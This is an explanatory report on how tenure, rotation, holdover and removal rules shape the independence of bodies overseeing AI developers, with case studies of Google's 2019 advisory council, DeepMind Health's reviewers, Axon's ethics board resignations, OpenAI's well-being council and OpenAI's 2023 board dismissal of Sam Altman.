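# Tenure, rotation and holdover rules for bodies that oversee AI developers

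## How membership rules make an overseer independent or dependent

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have several kinds of overseers. The companies set up some of them, such as ethics boards, safety committees and trusts that hold special shares. Governments and international organisations run others, from regulators that can take a company to court to panels of scientists who write reports. Each body's membership rules, often a few paragraphs in a charter or statute, determine who gets a seat, for how long, and what it takes to lose it.

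An overseer is most useful when it disagrees with the developer it checks. Members who expect to lose their seats for disagreeing have a reason not to, and over time this can lead to capture, where the overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees or of whoever appoints it. Membership rules also determine whether the body has enough members to meet. A rule that improves independence can sometimes damage this continuity, and vice versa.

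### Which bodies can bind a developer

An advisory committee gives opinions and somebody else decides. In the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* (2024), Congress declared that the function of committees advising federal agencies "should be advisory only" and left every decision to the official or agency concerned. Committees inside companies are in a weaker position. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that senior management or the directors can disband an internal board at their discretion, and that nobody can enforce its decisions.

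A content oversight board reviews a platform's decisions to take posts down or leave them up. Its decisions can bind the company if the company has agreed to that by contract, as Meta has with its Oversight Board. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no other company ethics board with binding powers. They added that even a binding decision does not physically force the company to do anything. The worst legal consequence of ignoring one is liability under the contract.

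A board committee is a small group of the company's own directors. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* lets a board give a committee nearly all of its powers, but not the power to change the bylaws or approve matters that the law requires to go to shareholders. A committee whose mandate covers product releases can therefore stop one. Few AI developers have a board committee for this purpose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers on whether they had a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety, and only OpenAI and the Korean company Naver scored above 25 per cent.

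A trust is an arrangement in which trustees hold money or shares for a stated purpose. Its influence over a developer is mostly indirect, because the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors, and the directors run the company.

A public regulator can legally bind companies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, issues binding regulations, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). An expert panel assesses evidence and publishes its findings. One example is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly established and which developers are free to ignore.

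Membership rules matter more when a body can make binding decisions than when it can only advise. Complete job security on an advisory committee protects little beyond the members' candour. A developer has a far stronger motive to influence who sits on a body that can stop a product.

### Appointment

The developer, a government, an outside institution or the sitting members may appoint a body's members. A body is self-electing if its sitting members choose their own successors. Schuett and colleagues favour this arrangement for later members, arguing that a company that keeps making the appointments can steer the board over time. Someone still has to choose the founding members, and that choice affects the board for years because a self-electing body tends to pick new members who resemble its current ones. Schuett and colleagues suggest leaving the choice to a special formation committee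 with enough time and expertise.

Self-election also helps continuity because members can fill an empty seat without waiting for a busy or hostile outsider. But if the body shrinks below its quorum, the smallest number of members who must take part for it to act, it may lose the power to elect the members it needs to restore that quorum. Self-election weakens accountability, too, because no outside appointer can correct a body that has drifted from its purpose or that the developer has won over.

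### Term and renewal

A term is the period for which a member is appointed, and renewal is reappointment for a further term. A term sets how long a member normally serves, which helps a body plan, but by itself it gives limited protection against dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and “For Cause” Removal Provisions* (2026), which covers officials whom the US president appoints, says that a fixed term alone "might inhibit, but not prevent" dismissal.

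Renewable terms give the appointer influence over members after they are appointed. For example, two members could each serve nine years, one on a single nine-year term and the other on a three-year term that the appointer can renew twice. Once appointed, the member with the single term has nothing more to gain from the appointer. The other member needs the appointer to renew her term at the end of year three and again at the end of year six. Even if the appointer makes no threats, a member who wants to stay can guess which votes will count against her and adjust them, perhaps without quite noticing. She doesn't have the other member's freedom until year seven, when no renewals remain.

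Whoever decides on renewal, whether the developer or someone else, has influence over members who want another term. In a body that elects its own members, the pressure comes from colleagues, who may punish a member for being difficult but have less reason to punish her for being difficult with the developer.

A single long term also has drawbacks. A poor appointee stays for years, and AI changes so fast that an expert's knowledge can go out of date well before the term ends. Members who cannot be reappointed may also be tempted to favor a developer, because they still need a next job and the developer may be offering one. Researchers have studied how much term length matters in practice mostly at central banks, courts and company boards.

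### Staggering

Staggering means setting terms to expire on different dates, so only part of a body can be replaced at once. It is a form of rotation, the planned replacement of members, chairs or committee seats at set intervals. Its effect on a new appointer, such as a new government or chief executive, can be calculated from the expiry dates.

If a body has an odd number of seats, N, and terms of T years, with one term expiring every T/N years, a majority is (N+1)/2 seats. An appointer who starts with no allies on the body and fills each seat as it opens therefore gains a majority at the ((N+1)/2)th expiry. The first expiry may come anywhere from a day to T/N years after the appointer arrives, so the majority comes between ((N−1)/2) × T/N and ((N+1)/2) × T/N years after arrival.

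If five members serve staggered five-year terms, one seat opens each year, and a new appointer can fill a third seat, and so a majority, between two and three years after arriving. If all five terms end together, the appointer can fill every seat on a single date, which could be a week or almost five years after arriving.

If the appointer is equally likely to arrive at any point in the cycle, the average wait to take over the body is T/2 under both schemes, or two and a half years here. Staggering reduces the role of luck, because nobody takes over the five-seat body in the first two years and nobody has to wait longer than three. An appointer who holds office for four years will fill four of the five staggered seats. If all the terms expire together, the same appointer has a four-in-five chance of filling every seat and a one-in-five chance of filling none.

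Only longer terms postpone the handover itself. With seven seats and fourteen-year terms, the length US law sets for Federal Reserve governors, the fourth term expires six to eight years out, beyond a single four-year presidency.

Staggering also helps continuity, because four of the five members carry over at each change and can teach the newcomer the work.

All of this assumes that members serve their full terms, and many do not. Feinstein and Zaring (2024) found that members of US regulatory commissions have been leaving sooner than they used to, which they say reduces both the commissions' experience and their insulation from politics. Each early exit lets the appointer fill a seat sooner. Some statutes limit the effect by appointing a replacement only for the rest of the departed member's term, so the seat's later expiry dates don't change.

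Companies can also stagger their boards. Delaware lets a company divide its directors into as many as three classes, with one class up for election at each annual meeting. On a nine-seat board with three equal classes, a challenger has to win seats at two annual meetings to hold a majority. This protection depends on the meetings taking place. Anchor Glass Container Corporation had held no annual meeting for over four years when a judge concluded, in a ruling that FindLaw reproduces, that the missed elections left every board seat open at the next meeting.

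### Holdover

Holdover is service that continues after a term has expired, usually until a successor takes office. It is the default for company directors in Delaware, where Section 141(b) of the General Corporation Law keeps each director in office until a successor "is elected and qualified", unless the director resigns or is removed first. Many public bodies have a similar clause. In one opinion, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, chose the reading of such a clause that would "promote a complete, fully functioning Board".

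The trade-off appears in the same five-seat body, with staggered five-year terms and a quorum of three, if the appointer makes no appointments.

| Terms expired | Without holdover | With holdover |
|---|---|---|
| One | Four members | Five members, one past term |
| Two | Three members, the bare quorum | Five members, two past term |
| Three | Two members, no quorum | Five members, three past term |

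Without holdover, the body stops working at the third expiry, between two and three years in, which is also when an active appointer would have gained a majority. An appointer who dislikes the body can therefore disable it by making no appointments, which attracts less notice than packing it with friends. A year earlier, at the second expiry, one illness or conflict of interest is already enough to prevent a meeting.

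Holdover keeps all five seats filled, so the body can go on working. But the appointer can replace an expired member at any time, including the week after an unwelcome vote. Once three members are holding over, a majority of the body can be replaced this way. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Removal of Holdover Officials Serving on the Federal Housing Finance Board* (1997) relies on this reasoning. It quotes a federal appeals court's observation in *Swan v. Clinton* (1996) that for a holdover member "an unpopular decision may lead the President to nominate a successor immediately". The Office concluded that the president could dismiss such members without cause, since they had no independence left to protect. Its conclusion is not neutral, because it was advising the president on the president's own powers, but the court had already refused to read removal protection into the holdover period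 of a similar board.

When the Senate must confirm a successor, the president cannot replace a holdover member alone. The Office worried that if holdover members were protected from dismissal, the Senate could keep them in their seats indefinitely by refusing to confirm anyone else.

Like a holdover clause, a quorum rule can let a body keep operating when seats are vacant. At the Railroad Retirement Board, a US agency with three seats, the quorum was a majority of the members then in office, so the Office noted that the board could continue with one or two people. Delaware's default is stricter, requiring a majority of the total number of directors, though a company's bylaws can lower it to as little as a third. A low quorum makes it easier to operate through vacancies, but it also lets very few people speak for the body.

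### Removal

Removal at will lets an appointer dismiss a member without giving a reason, while removal for cause requires one of a list of grounds, such as misconduct or neglect of duty. Removal at will cancels most of the protection the other rules provide. It lets the appointer end a nine-year term at any time, and an appointer who can also fill the empty seats can control all five seats of the staggered body on the first day.

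The Congressional Research Service judges that a fixed term combined with a rule allowing dismissal only for cause has restrained dismissals more clearly than a fixed term alone. Among US executive bodies with several members, it counted 33 where the president, with the Senate's consent, fills at least one full-time seat, and it found for-cause rules in the statutes of 16. These rules protect members only as far as courts are willing to enforce them. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the for-cause protection of FTC commissioners but upheld that of the Federal Reserve's governors on the same day.

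Under section 141(k) of Delaware's corporation law, holders of a majority of the voting shares can by default remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. If the board is staggered, shareholders can remove directors only for cause unless the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Without the for-cause requirement, one shareholder vote could remove a board whose staggered terms were supposed to take years to turn over. Another rule matters for trusts. If the certificate gives one class of shares the right to elect a director, only that class votes on removing the director without cause.

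For ethics boards, Schuett and colleagues recommend that removal require both a special majority and a special reason, and that members never be removed for their substantive decisions. This recommendation is sound but incomplete, because a developer that cannot dismiss a member may still be able to abolish the body, underfund it or narrow its remit, any of which has the same effect as a dismissal. Strict removal rules also harm continuity, since a member who has stopped attending may be hard to replace while still counting towards the size of the body.

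### The purpose trust

Some designers of AI oversight have used a purpose trust, which pursues a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries, to try to keep the power to make appointments, or the money, outside the developer's control. Meta's Oversight Board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust both rely on one.

In an ordinary trust, a founder gives property to trustees, who manage it for the beneficiaries, and the beneficiaries can sue if the trustees misbehave. Thomas, Duda and Maurer explain in *Independence With a Purpose* that courts were wary of trusts without beneficiaries because nobody could enforce them. Outside charity, judges tolerated a few, for the care of graves or animals, if the trustee was willing to carry out the purpose. Delaware has since passed a statute that makes a trust valid for any declared purpose "not impossible of attainment", with no limit on its duration.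 The model law that many other states have adopted caps such trusts at 21 years. The Delaware statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, also allows the trust's terms to appoint someone to enforce it.

A purpose trust separates property from the company that gave it. The founder, usually the developer, decides who appoints the trustees, how long they serve, who can dismiss them and who may go to court if they neglect the purpose. Depending on those terms, the trust can be a very independent overseer or a rather dependent one.

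### A test for rules under pressure

A charter shows what protection members have on paper. To judge how well that protection works, one has to find a case where the body opposed the developer, or whoever appoints its members, and check whether the members kept their seats, whether the body kept a quorum, and whether it still acted.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that a power to stop an AI system is "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it. To judge whether a supervisor is independent, they ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. They argue largely from analogies with banking, aviation and other trades, and concede that none of the theories they draw on establishes that their proposals would work. The point about untested powers holds without that support, because if a body has never obstructed anyone, its independence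 has not been tested on a real occasion.

The three questions can have different answers. Members may keep their seats while vacancies leave the body without a quorum. A body can also keep all its members and still hold back when it matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse. It voiced concerns about the bank for years and used many of those powers, but had not used the strongest of them when the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. And a body may act quickly after a clash only because the appointer has refilled it, which is why the question about seats is whether the same people who caused the trouble keep theirs.

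Members who resign in protest have not been removed, and their departure may embarrass a developer more than any vote could. But it also leaves the body with fewer people to resist the next decision, and perhaps without a quorum.

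## Advisory councils that companies could end at will: Google, DeepMind Health, Axon and OpenAI

Resignation matters most to members of advisory councils, who have few other ways to put pressure on a company. Between 2016 and 2025, Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, the police-equipment maker Axon and OpenAI each recruited such a council, and three of the four no longer exist. The members were outsiders with other jobs. Each company chose its council's first members and was free to ignore the council's advice. None of the councils appears to have been a separate legal entity, so a company could end its council without dismissing anybody.

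### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019, to advise it on matters such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, named eight members in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). They included the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former US diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. All eight were to serve through 2019 and meet four times, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a report on their discussions.

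Walker gave no rules for renewing, replacing or removing a member. Because all members' service would end at the same time, Google could have appointed an entirely new council in 2020 or chosen not to appoint one.

By 1 April almost a thousand Google employees, academics and other technology figures had signed a letter protesting against the council's make-up, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). Much of the anger was about James. Schuett and colleagues describe two of the appointments as controversial and note that they set off petitions inside Google to remove those members. Acquisti announced on Twitter that he had resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. On 4 April Google added a note to Walker's post, in which it said that the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment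 and that the company was ending it.

The members never had the chance to disagree with Google, so nobody knows whether they would have kept their seats if they had. The appointment process failed. Google had presented a finished list, and people who objected to a name on it could only petition the company. Removing James would have let a petition decide who gave Google independent advice. Keeping her risked losing more members and the trust of many staff. Google avoided the choice by ending the council, which took only a paragraph on a blog.

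Schuett and colleagues recommend using a formation committee to choose founding members. Such a committee could have heard objections before Google named anyone. They also advise companies to consider how the public will see a candidate, since a highly controversial member may put others off and damage the board's credibility. This is sensible, but a company's harshest critics also tend to be controversial, and the company could use the advice to justify leaving them out.

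### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, the British AI company that Google bought in 2014, gave its reviewers far more freedom. In February 2016 it founded a health unit, DeepMind Health, and announced a panel of nine Independent Reviewers. The unit's main product was Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff to patients at risk of acute kidney injury. Testing it required patient records from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, and many people worried about a Google company holding such records.

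Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind founder, chose the reviewers himself. He wanted people with a reputation for integrity who would get angry when necessary and "yell at us". The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) said in its first annual report that its members had signed no non-disclosure agreement and could speak to the press at any time. They elected their own chair, the former MP Julian Huppert, ran their own secretariat and set their own agenda. Their only obligation was to publish a report each year. They were unpaid, but DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year to spend on any outside expert without asking the company. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to raise the budget.

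The reviewers used the money to hire a lawyer, security testers and specialists in how clinicians use equipment. In July 2017 they published the results and their own criticisms, including that DeepMind had done too little to address public fears about its links with Google. The day before, the UK's Information Commissioner, who enforces data-protection law, had ruled that the Royal Free broke that law when it gave DeepMind patient details for testing Streams. The reviewers' lawyer had reached the same view as the Commissioner on one important point, that DeepMind was processing the data on the hospital's behalf. This finding favoured DeepMind, but it is easier to believe because the reviewers chose the lawyer and wrote the brief themselves.

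Each reviewer had a one-year term, which the panel found too short to understand the subject properly. Suleyman had chosen the reviewers himself, an "ad hoc" method that the panel said could not continue. The panel proposed three-year terms, with sitting members serving one, two or three more years to stagger the terms. No more than a third of the members would leave in any year, and nobody could have more than one extension. The chair would face election every year and serve at most two consecutive years.

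The second report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), published in June 2018, instead set out new terms that DeepMind had proposed and the panel had accepted. Appointments would still last one year, with a "suggested" total of up to three. The chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new reviewers together, but DeepMind's Head of Applied AI would make the final decision. The company also asked for at least five working days' notice before the reviewers published anything other than the annual report, so that it could respond.

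Reviewers would now receive £6,157 a year, which they could direct to a charity. The panel had asked for pay because the workload was shutting out people whose employers would not donate their time. But in its first report it had written that payment should come with fixed terms and more independent appointment. Terms stayed at a year, and the company could veto any newcomer. The reviewers now had a small income to lose as well as a seat. There is no sign that this softened the second report, but the arrangement was less independent than the one they had asked for.

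Rotation worked once. Huppert stepped down as chair after two years, under a limit the reviewers had set themselves, and three new reviewers were ready to replace three of the original nine. The panel had also drawn up twelve principles, on subjects from privacy to reasonable profit, and intended to judge DeepMind Health against them every year.

Less than five months later, on 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* (2018) that the Streams team would join Google. Research Professional News reported that the move would also end the panel. *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, published by the business-information trade body BIIA, gives the explanation that the panel was "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity" and the unit was now becoming part of something global.

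The reviewers' concerns may also have played a part. The following April, Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* relayed a Wall Street Journal account in which members had questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. In their first report the reviewers had called their access "almost unfettered", so either their access got worse or some of them changed their minds about it. The reviewers had pressed DeepMind for two years to be clearer about its relationship with Google, and they lost their role when that relationship changed most. However, none of these accounts shows that Google ended the panel because of its criticism.

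The staggered terms that the reviewers wanted would not have protected the panel, because Google could end it without removing or replacing any members. The panel was attached to a business unit, and Google apparently had no obligation to keep it once the unit moved.

### Axon's drones

Axon makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras. Its AI Ethics Board consisted of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, and the company's directors appointed the first members. According to Schuett and colleagues, Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting attended, and the board held two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between.

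For some years Axon often took the board's advice. It kept facial recognition off its body cameras and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. In May 2022, after more than a year of discussion, the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. The trial would have covered only situations in which using a drone might keep a police officer from firing a gun. The members knew that Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls that a responsible trial would need. They had begun writing a public report.

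On 2 June, less than ten days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, with AI-powered surveillance to activate them. The board had never considered such a use. Its chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, later told The Markup (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, as its operating principles required.

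Nine members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always understood their role to be "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but that this time it had also broken its commitment to consult them. The board had voted 8–4 against the trial, so at least one of the nine had supported a limited use of the drones, which suggests that this complaint influenced the resignations. (Schuett and colleagues count eleven members, but an 8–4 vote requires twelve.)

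### What the resignations achieved

Axon halted the drone programme. In Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith calls it "unfortunate" that members withdrew before the company could address their technical questions. The digital-rights group EFF (2022) thanked both the board and the people who had protested on social media for thwarting the plan, "for now". EFF was not a neutral judge, because one of its own staff was among the nine. The board's effect is impossible to separate from the public's, but the resignation of nine well-known experts four days after an announcement is likely to make a public protest bigger.

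In January 2023, the members who had resigned published the report they had been working on. According to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, it gave their reasons for the May vote for the first time. They recommended that a human should always make the decision to use force and that local lawmakers should approve any use of the drones. But after leaving the board, they no longer had an early view of Axon's plans. In their resignation statement, they had called this one of the most valuable things about the board because it let them warn the public about products that did not exist yet.

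The pause was temporary. In April 2023 Axon wrote on its website that it saw longer-term opportunities for robots carrying "less-lethal" payloads, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and unmanned ground vehicles. By September Axon still had no Taser drone for sale. This is weak evidence that the resignations worked, because Friedman had said at the time that a product was a couple of years away even on Axon's own best timeline.

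The board did not recover, and in September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises it on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls the council independent, but one of the company's executive vice presidents leads it. The Markup found no public reports or operating principles from the new council, and found that the old board's reports had apparently disappeared from Axon's website. In a shareholder proposal, a foundation complained that Smith had still not committed to following the council's advice.

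So the members stopped a product for a while, but the company ended up with a weaker overseer. Mass resignation carries this risk because members can use it only once, and the company then chooses their successors and writes the new rules. It can pick people who are less likely to resign, or tell them less. Members who threaten to resign keep their seats if the threat works, but the company has to believe them and care about the publicity. The number of members who resign also matters. Acquisti resigned from Google's council on his own, when the controversy around it was already large, and it is hard to see what difference his departure made.

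The nine had good reason to resign. Axon had just shown that it would ignore both the board's advice and its promise to ask for it, and if they had stayed, they would have appeared to endorse the plan. Ryan Calo, a law professor who was one of the nine, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop".

### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025 to advise it on how ChatGPT and the video app Sora affect people's emotions and mental health. The council is separate from the company's nonprofit board and its safety committee. Its members are mostly psychologists and other researchers who study technology and mental health. Several had already advised OpenAI informally on parental controls.

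OpenAI published almost no membership rules for its well-being council. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), it promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings but set no term, renewal procedure or grounds for removal. It also stated that decisions rest with the company: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". The council began with eight members. By June 2026 OpenAI's page named six and didn't explain why the other two had gone. They may have resigned, or OpenAI may have dropped them. If OpenAI had published terms, outsiders could at least tell whether the two members' terms had ended.

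Hours after OpenAI presented the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026 and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to access it. One member, citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned against creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it planned to go ahead regardless.

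In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of erotic content in ChatGPT. Later that month The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. In September *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, still gave no launch date. ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content, although OpenAI had not given up the idea.

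OpenAI might well have delayed the launch even without a council. The council's members wanted the product stopped, and so far it has not appeared, but staff and investors also objected, and OpenAI's stated reasons included other priorities and technical problems. At times the company's age-detection system had classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million under-age users a week, that error could have let millions of them into erotic chats.

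The members' own position is a little more encouraging, because OpenAI kept working with them after they opposed a product that the chief executive had announced in person. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which OpenAI published in late February, credits them with helping on a feature that lets adult users designate a trusted contact. OpenAI has not announced since then that the council is ending. Unlike Axon's board, the council objected without a mass resignation. The public learned of the objection through leaks to the press, which are an unreliable substitute for a right to publish but allowed the members to be heard without resigning. If OpenAI launches adult mode, the members will have to decide whether to stay.

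### Designing a council that is harder to end

Schuett and colleagues divide ethics boards by legal form into internal and external ones. An internal board consists of company employees, who know how the firm works and can learn things informally. But the company controls both the board and their jobs, so arguing against a profitable product is risky for them. An external board is a legally separate nonprofit or company that has a contract with the developer. Its experts can be directors of that entity, or contractors to it or to the developer.

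A board set up as a separate entity can make a developer's promises enforceable. It also frees members from the company's internal incentives, and one board could serve several developers, which would spread the cost and build up experience. But outsiders wait longer for information and understand the company's culture less well. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external board, because it would reduce the company's own power.

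The four councils fit neither description, because their members were outsiders who depended on the company for information but had no separate entity behind them. A contract would probably have helped most at Axon. If the duty to consult the board had been contractual, the members could have threatened to sue before they resigned. Axon could doubtless have afforded the damages, but it would have had to consider them before making the announcement. At DeepMind Health, a contract would have needed a clause binding whoever took over the unit. A panel that also reviewed other health-technology companies could have survived losing one client.

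Schuett and colleagues separate the power to suggest a candidate from the power to choose one. The board's current members, the company's directors or the general public can suggest candidates, but the board itself decides. In 2018, DeepMind Health let its panel's chair help with nominations but had an executive make the decision.

They list expiry of a term as one of three ways to leave a board, alongside resignation and removal, but recommend no particular length. The DeepMind reviewers' reason for three-year terms was that one year was not enough to learn the job. The case for longer terms is stronger for a board that rarely meets. At Axon's pace, a member with a one-year term would have attended two official meetings.

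Schuett and colleagues recommend strict limits on removing members. Such limits can make a bad appointment harder to undo, and Google would have benefited from an orderly way to undo one. They would also have done little to protect these councils, because no company in the four cases is known to have removed a member for giving unwelcome advice. Only the two unexplained departures at OpenAI leave room for doubt. The councils at Google and DeepMind Health ended entirely, and Axon replaced its board after most of the members had left. A rule against early dissolution would have addressed this larger danger. For example, a company could promise to keep a council for at least three years, set aside funding for the whole period, and publish a final report if it closes the council early.

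Direct payment gives the company leverage, so Schuett and colleagues prefer an indirect route, such as a trust that the company funds several years in advance. They also mention philanthropists as a possible source. The DeepMind reviewers considered asking a foundation to pay them, which they thought would be more independent. But they saw that people might ask why a charity should save DeepMind money, and they chose payment from the company. That objection is fair for a company as rich as Google's parent, and a trust would meet it because the company would still pay.

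Publication is comparatively easy. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board without binding powers can put pressure on a company by making its decisions public. To do this, members need the right to publish without permission, which DeepMind's reviewers had, and an outlet the company does not control. Axon could remove the old board's reports from its own website, but not the resignation statement, which the members had published through the Policing Project, the research centre at New York University that Friedman founded.

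## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee

A nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controls the business that makes ChatGPT, and the nonprofit's directors can replace the people who run that business. In November 2023 they dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. OpenAI has since given safety oversight to a committee of the nonprofit board and promised two US states that the committee will keep its powers.

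### A board that elected itself

A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect its directors, and at OpenAI the directors elected each other. The January 2016 bylaws, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for charities in California, made every serving director a "member" of the corporation. Only members could elect or remove directors or amend the bylaws.

Directors had one-year terms, but they all stayed in office if the members did not hold the annual election. The term also gave them no security, because a majority of the members could remove a director at any time "with or without cause".

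The directors could also remove a colleague without warning. A board meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, and the board could act without a meeting only if all the directors agreed in writing. When the same people acted as members, they needed no meeting or notice, only as many signatures as the votes needed to win with everyone present. Four of six directors could therefore sign a document removing the other two and then, as the only remaining directors, dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written agreement.

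The nonprofit now has eleven directors, so OpenAI must have amended these bylaws since, at least to change their limit of seven. The removal rule seems to have lasted until 2023. According to *Non-profit motives*, an Economist article from the week of the crisis, a majority of the directors could still add or remove a director.

These directors represented humanity instead of OpenAI's investors, and they decided when the company had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board, and its licence covered only pre-AGI technology. Its future access therefore depended on the board's judgement.

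### Six directors and four votes

OpenAI began 2023 with nine directors. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were founders who worked at the company, and the other six were outsiders. Three of the outsiders had left by the summer: Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Nobody had replaced them by November.

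When the board had nine members, a majority was five, so the six outsiders could have dismissed the chief executive without any founder's vote. After the board shrank to six, a majority was four, and the three remaining outsiders needed a founder to join them. Those outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The vacancies also tended to last, because the founders and the outsiders had three votes each and could block one another's candidates.

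Sutskever cast the fourth vote. He had been thinking about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

The four directors in the majority were just enough to approve the dismissal. On a full board, they would have had to persuade one more director. That might have prevented the dismissal, or it might have led to a better-prepared one with an additional director to defend it.

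### The dismissal and the return

On 17 November 2023 the four directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company the same day.

Toner testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from social media, and called this one example of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight (*OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, Daily Journal, 2026).

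An independent review found that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). For a board like this one, the two are hard to separate, because part-time directors know mostly what management tells them. If they cannot trust that information, they cannot judge whether a product is safe.

The directors gave the staff little explanation. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and then to anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many signers held stakes in the company and were waiting for a planned sale of employee shares. Investors also pressed for Altman's return.

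On 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers took the third seat. As a concession to the outgoing directors, Altman returned without his board seat, which he did not regain until March 2024, after the review.

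The three directors could legally have stayed. Nobody had voted them out, and neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote. But if they had stayed, they would have controlled a company that had lost nearly all its staff. Although they had power over Altman, the company's value depended on employees who were free to leave.

Witnesses at the trial accused the board of following bad legal advice, but experts told Atkins (2026) that poor governance was the more likely cause of the ouster (*OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*).

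### What other membership rules would have changed

Longer terms would have made no difference, because the directors resigned, and a director can resign from a term of any length. Staggered terms would not have helped either, because OpenAI had no outside appointer for them to slow down and the resignations opened three seats at once.

A rule allowing removal only for cause would have helped Altman. The majority voted Altman and Brockman off the board, and such a rule might have kept both on it, unless a lack of candour counted as cause. The majority could still have dismissed Altman as chief executive, because the bylaws let the board remove officers freely, but it would have had to give him two days' notice of the meeting. Once Sutskever changed his mind, the board would have been split three against three, which would not have been enough to reinstate Altman but would have stopped the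 board from appointing anyone else.

A different way of choosing successors might have done more. Only the outgoing directors could appoint new ones, so they had to choose their successors while Altman's supporters were threatening to leave the company en masse. If an outside body had held that power, the staff could still have forced the directors to resign, but they would have had less influence over who replaced them. Anthropic, a rival developer, has partly adopted this approach by letting a separate trust choose most of its directors.

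Filling the three empty seats would have been simpler. Staff and investors would then have faced a larger board, probably including people they already knew and trusted, though this would not have guaranteed the board's survival.

### A safety committee with the chief executive on it

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Roth reports in *OpenAI has a new safety team* that Altman was one of its leaders, alongside D'Angelo and another director, the lawyer Nicole Seligman. The committee was to make recommendations, so Altman was helping to write safety advice for the company he ran as chief executive. In June, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency, joined the board and the committee, as Peters reported in *Former head of NSA joins OpenAI board*.

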